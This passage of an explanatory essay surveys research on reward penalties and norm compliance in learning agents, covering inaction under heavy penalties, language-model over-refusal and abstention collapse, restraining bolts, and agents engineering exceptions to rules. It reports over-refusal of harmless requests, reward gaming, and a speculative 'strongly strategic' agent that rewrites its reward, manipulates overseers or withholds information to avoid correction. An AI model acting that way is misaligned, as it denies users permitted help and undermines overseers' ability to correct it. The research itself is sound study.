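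Another of their tests shows why an agent may never discover compliance by itself. To write to a protected file, the agent had to read an access-control file and then request access. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its instructions included the rule, so a reward for reading it had nothing to reinforce. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with no successes. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every held-out task. Li and Shi therefore recommend including a few examples of compliant behaviour in training, and keeping a reward for finishing the task alongside any penalty.

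### Penalties and waiting in NormGym

NormGym, a simulated community by Li and colleagues, gives a more direct measure of the harm penalties can do. A newcomer enters one of ten public places, such as a café, where five to nine other agents are going about their business. The newcomer has to reach a target, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. One of 50 hidden norms applies. Some norms forbid certain doors or areas, and others govern when agents may move, how they queue or who may use which seats. A red X visible to everyone marks a violator for one step, so a newcomer could in principle learn from other agents' mistakes.

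The newcomer receives 10 for each of its two goals. It loses 0.1 per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for each violation. One violation cancels both goals, so the newcomer never gains by breaking the norm if a compliant path leads to the same goals. But these numbers can also make waiting look attractive. If agents may move only on even-numbered turns and the route is 20 moves long, an agent that ignores the norm commits ten violations and scores 20 − 2 − 200 = −182. One that moves on even turns and waits on odd ones needs 40 turns and scores 20 − 4 = 16. One that waits for all 100 turns scores −10, which is better than ignoring the norm but much worse than following it.

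Li and colleagues designed the test episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An agent could still avoid violations by never moving, so they report two measures. Task success gives half a point for each of the two goals, and joint success requires both goals and no violations.

They used Q-learning to train two kinds of neural network, a plain one and a convolutional one, which processes the map much as it would an image. For each norm, they trained a new network for a million steps. The table shows the networks' results, in per cent, on the café layout used in training.

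| Reward used in training | Task success, plain | Task success, convolutional | Joint success, plain | Joint success, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 100.0 | 98.3 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Penalties | 10.7 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Penalties plus reward for progress | 39.0 | 54.7 | 8.7 | 7.3 |

Penalties eliminated most of the task success and increased compliance very little. Out of 150 test episodes per network, joint success rose by two episodes for the plain network and six for the convolutional one.

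The version without the norm penalty also dropped the collision penalty, so some of the damage may come from the collision penalty instead. Waiting is also only a possible explanation for the failures. The penalised networks waited on about 55% of steps, but only about a fifth of their episodes consisted entirely of waiting. In most failed episodes, the agent moved but did not reach both goals.

The results for different kinds of norm fit the break-even condition. Under norms about doors and areas, which an agent might break only once or twice, penalised task success was 38.9% and 55.6%. Under norms about the timing and direction of movement, which an agent can break repeatedly, both networks scored zero. However, timing norms may also be harder to learn, which would produce the same pattern.

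In the last row of the table, each move towards the goal earned an extra 6 and each move away lost 6. Agents completed more of the task, as the condition predicts when trying becomes more valuable, but they did not reliably follow the norm. The three strongest language models tested had far higher joint success than either network, though even they often failed to work out the norm. Four smaller language models had lower joint success than both networks.

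### What driving rewards imply about crashing

A designer who fears an immobile agent can keep the penalty small, but it may then be too small to deter the behavior it punishes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. For nine of these, they could compare the total reward of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that never leaves its parking space. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed received the higher reward.

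Knox and colleagues then calculated how safe a car would have to be before driving scored better than staying parked. Suppose a successful trip earns *R* more than staying parked and a crash earns *C* less. Driving and parking score the same when the chance of success is *C*/(*R* + *C*). They converted this figure into kilometres per collision and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score at least as well as parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Real-world safety is the wrong standard for one of the nine, which was written for a racing game, but it is a fair standard for the other eight.

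Realistic penalties would bring back the problem of the parked car. To tolerate no more than one crash in 10,000 trips, a designer has to set *C* at 9,999 times *R*. A beginner that crashes on half its trips then loses an average of almost 5,000 times *R* per trip, so it learns to stay parked. This may be one reason published penalties are so light. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

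Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy collision penalty can leave a learner stuck not moving, but they don't think this justifies keeping the penalty light permanently. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value. The final reward should reflect how much risk people accept, which doesn't depend on the learner's skill.

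### Language models that refuse harmless requests

A language model can always decline to answer. If training penalises unsafe answers heavily and rewards helpful ones only slightly, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the model cannot tell whether an answer would count as unsafe. The model may then refuse harmless requests that merely sound sensitive, which is called over-refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures over-refusal with two sets of such requests, OR-Bench and XSTest. Models also learn to refuse by imitating examples, so penalties do not explain every needless refusal.

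The most detailed experiment on how a penalty can stop a model from answering used a penalty for wrong answers, not unsafe ones. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a scoring rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is the formula from the driving audit with *R* set to 1. At λ = 4, the model should answer if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

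Researchers trained a small language model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points overall. On 500 of the easy questions, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

Penalties on hard questions made the model less likely to answer easy ones too, because it decides whether to answer using parameters that all questions share. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A model that hardly ever answers also gets hardly any feedback about answering, so training could not undo the change. Designers usually add a second penalty for drifting from the original model, but its effect weakened along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average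 reward rose towards zero, so the training curve seemed to show progress.

In a single run, a larger model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. Other teams have used similar scoring rules without a collapse. Che and colleagues attribute this partly to those teams' training data, on which a model that answers every question may not lose points. To prevent the collapse, they make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, and they withhold low-confidence answers only once the model is in use. Trained this way, the small model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

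OpenAI changed the reward for unsafe answers in a different way. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This led to errors in both directions. The company's o3 model gave detailed instructions for igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused when the same request was worded a little more suspiciously. The new method uses this reward:

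reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but unhelpful, so it earns little. A refusal that includes reasons and a safe alternative can earn much more, as can a general answer that omits dangerous details.

When a designer subtracts a penalty, a large enough λ makes every risky attempt worse than refusing. If the designer instead multiplies helpfulness by a safety score, an unsafe answer earns zero rather than a negative reward, so a refusal that earns nothing cannot beat an attempt. But multiplying also deters risky answers less. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and an even chance of a safety score of 0 or 1, while a cautious overview is certainly safe and has a helpfulness of 0.4. The reward then favours the risky full answer, which averages 0.5, over the overview, which earns 0.4.

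The method did not make the models less safe overall. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained with the method was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Among safe answers, helpfulness on a four-point scale rose by more than a point for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless ones. This is good evidence that refusals became more useful, but weaker evidence about over-refusal, because the largest gain came on requests that a model often should refuse. On 620 prompts about biological risks, some of which only looked dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

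*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in safety training from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Newer measurements suggest that the easiest cases of over-refusal are becoming rare. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, so they do little to distinguish current models. The evidence is less clear for specialist requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers 19 models and biological research prompts, notes that companies now compete on low rates of false refusal but that no shared evidence supports their claims for scientific work.

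### When not acting is the right choice

Norms sometimes require giving up. Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather. OpenAI's policy requires its models to decline when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Under the scoring rule with λ = 4, a model with a 30% chance of being right should not answer. In each case the expected harm of acting outweighs the benefit, and a well-chosen penalty reflects this.

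A designer can judge an inactive agent by checking whether there was a compliant way to do the task. In NormGym, a planning program that knew the norm completed every test without a violation, so an agent that only waited had failed. The small language model could answer the easy questions correctly, so its silence was also a failure. The delivery robot is harder to judge if it cannot use the pavement without sometimes touching the grass. Whether it should stay at home then depends on how much its owner cares about the lawn and the parcels.

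A single penalty cannot express every preference of this kind. One certain violation has the same expected penalty as a hundred steps that each carry a 1% risk, so an agent trained only on λ treats them alike, apart from discounting. A designer might want the agent to refuse the certain violation but accept the hundred small risks. Ranking the norm strictly above the task removes the trade-off, but then even a tiny risk can outweigh any amount of useful work.

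In *Normative Profiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Alcaraz, Ceci and Bianculli offer designers a way to set this balance. They argue that an agent faces a dilemma whenever it has to weigh a norm against its task, even if no two norms conflict. Two parameters, called reluctance and prudence, place the agent on a scale from a pure utilitarian profile to a pure deontologist one. In four test scenarios, changing these parameters shifted the agent's behaviour in either direction. The designer still has to decide which profile suits the job, and choosing a profile doesn't by itself enable an agent to find a compliant route it has never tried.

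## The view that loopholes are drafting faults

A designer who penalises an agent for touching the lawn but forgets the flower bed has written a poor rule. Lawyers have long written better ones, with conditions, exceptions, deadlines and provisions for what happens after a breach. A penalty for a single event has none of these. One response to gaming is therefore to write norms for learning agents with similar care, in a formal language that a computer can check.

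Researchers in Vienna and Luxembourg, among them Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni, Benoît Alcaraz and Leendert van der Torre, have developed this approach in detail using deontic logic, the logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions. They make a strong case for treating loopholes as drafting faults, because they trace several failures to the wording of a norm and show that different wording removes them. None of them claims to have a rulebook without gaps.

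They also have reasons to prefer written norms to examples of human behaviour. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, notes that there may be too few examples for a given task, and that nobody has proposed a way to verify that the examples show ethical conduct. Anyone can inspect a written norm, but if an agent trained on examples misbehaves, its designer may be unable to work out why.

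### Obligations, exceptions and duties after a violation

In the 1990s, the logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot discussed the rules for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone has violated another obligation. An owner with a white fence has broken the rules, though less seriously than an owner with a brown one.

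Suppose the rules also permit a fence if the owner keeps a dog. An owner with a dog and a fence has done nothing wrong, because the exception overrides the ban. A logic for norms has to distinguish this owner from one who has a white fence but no dog, even if their gardens look the same. An owner who wants a fence can also game the exception by getting a dog. Alcaraz traces the theoretical study of norm avoidance to this period and cites the cottage as an example.

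Drivers face contrary-to-duty obligations too. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld imagine a rule that drivers must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes closer, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. A driver can't control the car behind, so the rules have to cover what to do once the gap is too small.

Joining the fence rules with "and", the obvious way to formalise them, loses the duty to paint. The combined statement is true if there is no fence and false if there is one, whatever its colour, so an agent rewarded for making it true gains nothing by painting a fence white. Giving each rule its own penalty fixes this, because a brown fence then incurs both penalties and a white fence only one.

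Another legal device, the "counts-as" rule, helps with near-equivalent acts by placing a concrete act under a more abstract heading. Neufeld gives the example of a ban on violating patient privacy. Opening a particular file breaks this ban only if another rule establishes that opening the file counts as violating privacy. The delivery robot's designer could similarly ban damage to the garden, then add that treading on the lawn counts as damage, as does treading on the flower bed. A reader can see from such rules what the ban is meant to protect, and the designer can add another kind of damage in one line.

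### The merchant who stalls

An ordinary reward depends on what the agent does now, but many norms depend on what it did earlier, such as whether a trader reached the market before sunset. In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It attaches rewards to conditions on the agent's history. Designers write these conditions in a temporal logic, which adds operators such as "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

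Software turns each condition into an automaton, a small machine that changes state when relevant events occur, as a turnstile unlocks after someone pays. The learner receives the automaton's current state along with information about its surroundings, so an ordinary method such as Q-learning can take the past into account.

The original bolt rewards the agent whenever its history satisfies a condition. This works badly for conditional norms, because a conditional statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If cars must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing, a car on an empty road satisfies the rule at every moment and keeps receiving the reward, so it can receive more by making the journey last longer.

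*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes a case where no size of reward solves this problem. A merchant earns 50 for collecting wood from a tree or ore from a rock, and 100 for each item it unloads at a market. The norm forbids cutting wood, and the merchant receives a reward *r* at every step on which it does not violate the norm. It starts in an area where bandits attack. It can fight its way out, or it can keep trying to escape and never succeed.

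With a discount factor of γ, three policies have these values:

- Fight, collect only ore and sell it: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)
- Fight, collect ore and wood and sell both: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − *r*γ⁴
- Keep trying to escape until the damage reaches its limit: *r*(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

The journey to market takes ten steps, so an obedient merchant collects *r* ten times. One that cuts wood loses *r* once, at step four. One that stays with the bandits lasts fifteen steps and collects *r* fifteen times, then receives a penalty of 50.

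The merchant obeys only if selling ore alone beats both alternatives. It beats cutting wood when *r* exceeds 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 at a discount factor of 0.9. It beats staying with the bandits when the five extra payments are worth less than the income from the ore plus the penalty avoided, which requires *r* to be below 59.99. No value of *r* meets both conditions, so the merchant cuts wood when *r* is below about 73.6 and stays with the bandits when it is higher.

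The table gives the value of each policy for several rewards and, in the last column, for a penalty on each violation instead. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Policy | Reward of 50 | Reward of 80 | Reward of 110 | Penalty of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell ore only | 401.0 | 596.4 | 791.8 | **75.4** |
| Cut wood, sell both | **435.9** | 611.6 | 787.3 | 70.9 |
| Stay with the bandits | 386.8 | **625.0** | **863.2** | −10.3 |

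A different discount factor could make the reward work. At 0.8, any *r* between about 76 and 123 would make the agent obey. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor to the agent's main task. They also saw the problem in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles to keep collecting rewards.

They solved this by penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance. The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligations as rules whose violation necessarily brings a sanction. The rewards for compliant steps disappear from all three formulas, and the wood-cutting policy loses *r*γ⁴. Whatever the size of the penalty, the obedient merchant's policy is worth 75.4 and staying with the bandits is worth −10.3. Only the lower limit on the penalty remains, so any penalty above 103.14 makes the merchant obey.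 The fault was in how the designer had expressed the norm, and rewording it removed the incentive to stall.

Detecting violations required similar care. The natural condition for breaking a ban on dangerous areas is that the merchant enters one at some point. Once true, this condition stays true for the rest of the episode, so a second visit makes no difference to the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. Otherwise, a merchant that had to cross one dangerous area would have had no reason to avoid the next.

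On a larger map, they gave this "normative" restraining bolt a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 if the merchant failed to surrender its goods during an attack. The merchant had to pass through the first area, where it gave up its goods, then detoured around the second, though this meant collecting fewer resources. Under different norms, with a penalty of 50 for missing a sunset deadline, it took a shorter and less profitable route to the market.

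They handled exceptions with a refund. Cutting wood carried a penalty of 100, but the merchant got the 100 back if it was not carrying any wood. In training, it learned to cut wood only once. The refund works as long as the merchant cannot easily change whether the exception applies. If it could drop its wood without loss, it could cut more under the same exception. Here, unloading goods anywhere but the market also drew a penalty, which made the trick less attractive.

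### Calculating the penalties

In the 2024 experiments, the designers still chose the size of each penalty by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) gives a way to calculate it. The method uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which keeps separate value estimates for different objectives. Each norm is a separate objective, and the designer only has to rank the norms.

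An algorithm computes the values of all policies that would be best under some combination of penalties. It selects the one that does best on the highest-ranked norm, breaking ties using the next norm and using the original task last. It then finds the smallest total penalty under which this policy outscores every other.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises its reward under these penalties will follow the ranking. If the norms never conflict, it will also minimise violations of each one. However, this guarantee applies to discounted violations, so at a discount factor of 0.9, two violations twenty steps from now count for less than a quarter of one violation now.

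In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, but the only route to the market passed through one. When only the ban on dangerous areas was in force, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. This was ordinary task avoidance, because setting out meant incurring a penalty. Adding the deadline gave the merchant a reason to go despite the penalty.

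The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. With both in force, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second and reached the market in time. The deadline norm ranked higher but had the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant already had an incentive to reach the market. A designer who gave the more important norm a larger penalty could easily have set the wrong penalties.

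For the earlier pair of norms on danger and surrender, the calculation gave 2.9 and 67.7, while the designers had chosen 5 and 120 by hand. Because the agent keeps a separate estimate for each norm, a designer can also suspend a norm or bring it back without retraining. In another test, permission to cut one piece of wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone and cut wood from the second.

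Finding the two penalties for the deadline and the danger ban took about two and a half hours on a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the map was small. In the worst case, the number of policies to consider grows exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states.

### Several norms in Pac-Man

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) gave up the exact calculation so that they could work in larger worlds. They trained neural networks under many combinations of penalties and kept the combination whose agent best balanced obeying its norms with scoring points. They tested this on a version of Pac-Man with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Eating a power pellet lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while, at 200 points each. Winning adds 500 points,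 and losing subtracts 500.

A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, and a "vegetarian" version permits eating the blue one. A "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. This conflicts with the vegan norm, and the hungry norm has priority when both apply. A contrary-to-duty norm requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost it should not have eaten.

The table shows averages for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common method that adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. The row without norms shows how often an unrestricted agent would have broken the vegan and hungry norms.

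| Norms in training | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games breaking the hungry norm | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 72.7% | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | 0.005 | – | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | 0.024 | – | 87.7% | 963 |
| Hungry | – | 5.6% | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | 1.03 | 3.6% | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and stopping | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90.0% | 1,030 |

The vegan agent almost never ate a ghost and won slightly more often than the unrestricted one. Its score was lower, but 3.64 ghosts are worth 728 points, more than the whole difference, so the lower score does not mean that it neglected the game. Under the conflicting norms, the agent had to eat one ghost to satisfy the hungry norm, and it ate 1.03 on average, which is close to the best possible result.

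The vegetarian agent was less successful at using its permission to eat blue ghosts. It ate 0.73 per game, compared with 1.82 for the unrestricted agent, probably because it had trouble telling the ghosts apart. An agent trained with deep Q-learning, the neural-network form of Q-learning, ate 1.90 blue ghosts and scored 1,214. It also ate the forbidden orange ghost about twice as often, though only once in about 19 games.

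Deep Q-learning did worse under the conflicting norms, using penalties the researchers had tuned for the other method. It broke the hungry norm in 40.6% of games and ate only 0.093 ghosts per game, so it ate a ghost in at most 9.3% of games. In the remaining half or so, it neither ate a ghost nor broke the hungry norm, so its score must never have reached 100. Pac-Man may have died early or held back from eating pellets, but we can't tell which from these averages. Either way, the norm has a loophole because its deadline depends on a score that the agent controls, and a deadline set by the clock would close it.

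The researchers also warn against ranking norms strictly, because a self-driving car that always put avoiding collisions first would never leave the garage. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a small loss on a higher-ranked one. In a test that combined the hungry and vegetarian norms, a stricter ranking improved compliance with the hungry norm only slightly and made compliance with the vegetarian norm much worse.

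These experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to follow several interacting norms in a game with random events. They provide less evidence about gaming norms, because the permission to eat blue ghosts is always in force and Pac-Man therefore has no exception to trigger.

### Exceptions that the agent causes

Alcaraz's version of Pac-Man does have such an exception, for eating orange ghosts in self-defence. Alcaraz infers from the rewards that an agent would seek these ghosts out, but does not report how often one did. The example comes from work by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022). *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* describes a program that checks each move of a trained agent and corrects it if it would break a norm. An agent that finished learning before the norm was introduced has had no chance to learn to exploit an exception.

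The thesis states that norm avoidance appeared in experiments, and cites Neufeld's 2024 work as one instance. The agent in that work entered deadlocks it could have avoided and committed violations in them. This is a failure, but the agent committed violations rather than escaping them. The evidence that learners seek out exceptions is therefore weaker than the argument that a reward can favour doing so.

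Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) first set out remedies in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, and Alcaraz's thesis develops a formal definition. An action is norm avoidant if it goes against a norm that an exception has defeated and the agent has no acceptable excuse. The thesis allows two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent had no fully compliant way to reach its goal.
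- The agent defeated the norm while pursuing another goal in a compliant way, and could not have reached that goal without defeating it.

This definition has a drafting problem of its own. It condemns an action when "at least one" of these conditions is "not met", so, read literally, it requires the agent to have both excuses. A car that drives on the pavement because a fallen tree blocks the only road has only the first excuse, yet the thesis treats its behaviour as correct. The definition fits the thesis's own examples only if one excuse is enough.

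To apply the idea, Alcaraz uses three functions, each of which gives 0 or −1 for a step. Compliance, *C*, is −1 if the agent acts against the norm. Defeat, *D*, is −1 if an exception is in force. Violation, *V*, combines them:

*V* = min(0, *C* − *D*)

A tram that speeds while on schedule has *C* = −1 and *D* = 0, so *V* = −1. If it speeds while late, *C* and *D* are both −1 and *V* is 0. A penalty based only on *V* is therefore the same whether the late tram was delayed by a fallen tree or waited on purpose.

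The remedy is to test whether the agent was responsible for the exception. As it learns, the agent estimates how each action affects the chance that the norm will be defeated. It is responsible if another available action was more likely to keep the norm in force than the one it chose. The tram that waits is responsible because it could have left on time. If a tree is on the track, every action leads to a delay, so the tram is not responsible.

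The estimates use the worst value along a path rather than the sum of the values at each step. With a sum, a long path would seem to involve more defeat than a short one simply because the exception stayed in force for more steps, and an agent could become "responsible" just by taking the longer route. The agent also keeps a record that it caused an exception, so it can take this into account when it later acts against the norm.

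### Three ways to choose an action

Alcaraz's methods all use lexicographic selection, in which the agent keeps the actions that are best by the most important criterion, chooses among those by the next criterion, and continues down the list. Reward is the last criterion, so no amount of it can compensate for a violation.

The simplest method, Lex, first minimises violations, then minimises acts against norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward. Before maximising reward, Lex-C also aims to reach as many goals as possible and then to comply with norms even when an exception applies. Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but does not penalise an agent for defeating a norm while properly pursuing another goal.

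Alcaraz compared these methods with a policy that only maximises reward in six small cases. Two involve a car that may use the pavement only when the road is blocked. Two involve an electricity user that may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It can take less so that it can buy cheap power and store it, or because it is sharing with its neighbours. The last two involve the tram.

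| Case | What the reward-maximising policy does | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no detour | Drives on the pavement | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Blocked road, with a detour | Drives on the pavement | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Electricity | Buys power in open violation | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Electricity, sharing with neighbours | Buys power in open violation | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
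| Tram | Waits, then speeds | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Tram at a busy stop | Speeds while on schedule | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Total right | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

When there is a detour, Lex fails because the agent did not block the road, so only reward separates the pavement from the detour. Lex-C takes the detour because it prefers a compliant route to the same goal. Lex and Lex-C both fail when the electricity user shares with its neighbours. They treat the user as responsible for the exception and don't let it buy power afterwards, although it had a good reason to take less. Lex-O excuses this and reaches both goals.

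The comparison makes norm avoidance look more common than it was. The reward-maximising policy got five cases wrong, but in three of them it broke the norm outright, which is unsurprising for a policy that ignores violations. It engineered an exception only once, in the simpler tram case. The comparison would be more informative if it also included an agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward without considering responsibility, because that agent is the most likely to exploit exceptions.

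Still, the methods support the view that better drafting can close loopholes. A designer who discovered the waiting tram could add a rule against waiting, then another against driving slowly, and so on. The responsibility test is a general rule against causing an exception and then taking advantage of it. It covers all of these cases because it applies to any action that makes an avoidable exception more likely.

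Alcaraz argues that such a rule suits machines better than people. A law against adopting a dog in order to leave the house during a lockdown would probably also prevent adoptions by people who simply wanted a dog, and owners could lie about their reasons. Artificial agents have no right to a dog and, under these methods, cannot lie about their intentions, so designers can hold them to a stricter standard than permissibility.

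### What the designer still has to supply

The six cases are tiny and contain no chance events, but strict ranking causes trouble when every action carries some risk, as Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler warn. The responsibility test has a similar weakness. If one road has a 2% chance of being blocked and another a 1% chance, a car that chooses the first is responsible for any blockage it meets, even if that road is much shorter. Alcaraz suggests a version of lexicographic selection that tolerates small differences at each stage. This would help with both problems, but someone would have to decide how much risk to tolerate.

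The restraining bolts have been tested in more realistic worlds, but the Pac-Man agents still received reliable labels for events such as eating a blue ghost. A real system would have to recognise these events itself, and its mistakes could lead to undeserved penalties or missed violations. Neufeld and colleagues suggest adding a component such as object detection, which they acknowledge would not be trivial. When they trained agents on images of the game, with the automata's states still supplied, the agents learned the simpler norms, but training failed for every set that combined the hungry norm with another. The researchers attribute this to the delay before the hungry norm's penalty.

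Designers also have to identify the agent's goals for Lex-C and Lex-O, and their choice can determine what counts as gaming. In the simpler tram case, waiting for more passengers only earns extra reward, so a tram that waits and then speeds is avoiding the norm. At the busy stop, serving the extra passengers is itself a goal, so waiting is legitimate. The tram does much the same thing in both cases, but the designer takes a different view of what the service is for.

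Alcaraz replies that Lex needs no goal labels and that existing algorithms might discover goals automatically. The thesis also presents a method for extracting exceptions from data, so designers need not write them all by hand. But finding useful intermediate goals does not establish which of them justify causing an exception. People may disagree even about the electricity case. Alcaraz thinks an agent that shares with its neighbours should be free to buy power afterwards, and recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees.

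The thesis calls its definition of responsibility preliminary and notes that other notions may suit legal questions better. It adds that two agents might cooperate, each causing the exception the other needs, so that neither is responsible for its own. Alcaraz also doubts that a program can easily tell a real exception from a duty outweighed by another duty unless it has more expert knowledge than these methods use.

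The formal definition also doesn't cover all gaming, because it applies only when an exception has defeated a norm. When the delivery robot tramples the flower bed under a rule that mentions only the lawn, no exception applies and the robot does nothing the rule forbids. Compliance, defeat and violation are all 0, and all three methods let the robot continue. A counts-as rule would bring the flower bed under a ban on damaging the garden, but only if the designer had thought of flower beds.

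## The view that no list of penalties can be complete

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that a designer's written reward will usually leave something out. They compare the designer of a learning agent to an employer who draws up a contract with a worker.

### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

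Their argument begins with an ideal, complete contract, which would fix what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance and would be enforced. A worker who cared only about pay would then do exactly what the employer wanted. A reward function has the same form, since it assigns a number to each action in each state. If those numbers always matched what people value, an agent could gain nothing by gaming them.

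Real contracts fall short of this. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Economists and lawyers have identified reasons for such gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels in reward design. The table shows how these reasons apply to the delivery robot.

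| Why a contract has a gap | A similar gap in the robot's reward |
|---|---|
| The parties do not foresee a circumstance | The designer never thinks of the flower bed |
| Another term would cost too much effort to work out and write | The designer knows about the flower bed but leaves it out to save a week's work |
| A court could not verify the fact | No sensor can detect crushed bulbs under the soil |
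| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward after a trial |
| The parties leave the question to a judge | The designer leaves doubtful cases to a human reviewer |
| One party stays silent for strategic reasons | The designer hides some information so that the robot does not learn the wrong lesson from it |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some rewards are bad simply because they were badly drafted, but they conclude that misspecification in general is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for it.

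Some of the reasons in the table are stronger than others. Drafting takes less work when software helps, and a designer who leaves a gap on purpose hasn't made a mistake. Limits on foresight and verification are harder to remove. Even so, the argument shows that lists of penalties are usually incomplete, not that they always are. Osei's cleaning grid was small enough for a complete list. An omission is also harmless unless the reward favours the omitted behaviour. For example, a robot with no reason to go near the pond needs no penalty for falling into it. Theorems on proxy rewards cover when the remaining omissions are dangerous.

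### Weakly and strongly strategic agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an agent's goal can conflict with what people want, much as a worker's interests can conflict with an employer's, even though a designer chooses the agent's goal. The agent pursues the reward as written. Where this differs from what people want, the agent may do well by its own reward at people's expense, or people may do well at the expense of its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such an agent weakly strategic. The delivery robot is an example, because it tramples the bed for reward but does not try to influence the reward itself.

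A strongly strategic agent would do that too. It might rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate the people in charge of it. The robot's designer can fill a gap later by adding the flower bed to the list, but a strongly strategic agent that expected such a change might withhold information to prevent it. The designer might have to compensate the agent for giving up its old reward, much as a firm pays to escape a contract that no longer suits it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called this part of their analysis speculative.

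They also suggest a way to tell how far such an agent's goals are from ours. An agent loses more from human intervention when its goals are very different from people's, so its willingness to ask for human input might indicate that its goals are similar. Counting its questions would not be enough, though, because it could ask only where it expected people to agree with it. Composer's surplus of questions also shows that a faulty reward can make even a weakly strategic learner ask too often.

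### Rewarding only what can be measured

Rewarding only part of a job can also make people do the rest of it worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with a dispute about teachers' pay. Standard tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores gives teachers a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

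In one version of their model, where tests measure work on basic skills exactly, the best bonus for an extra hour of that work is

bonus = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

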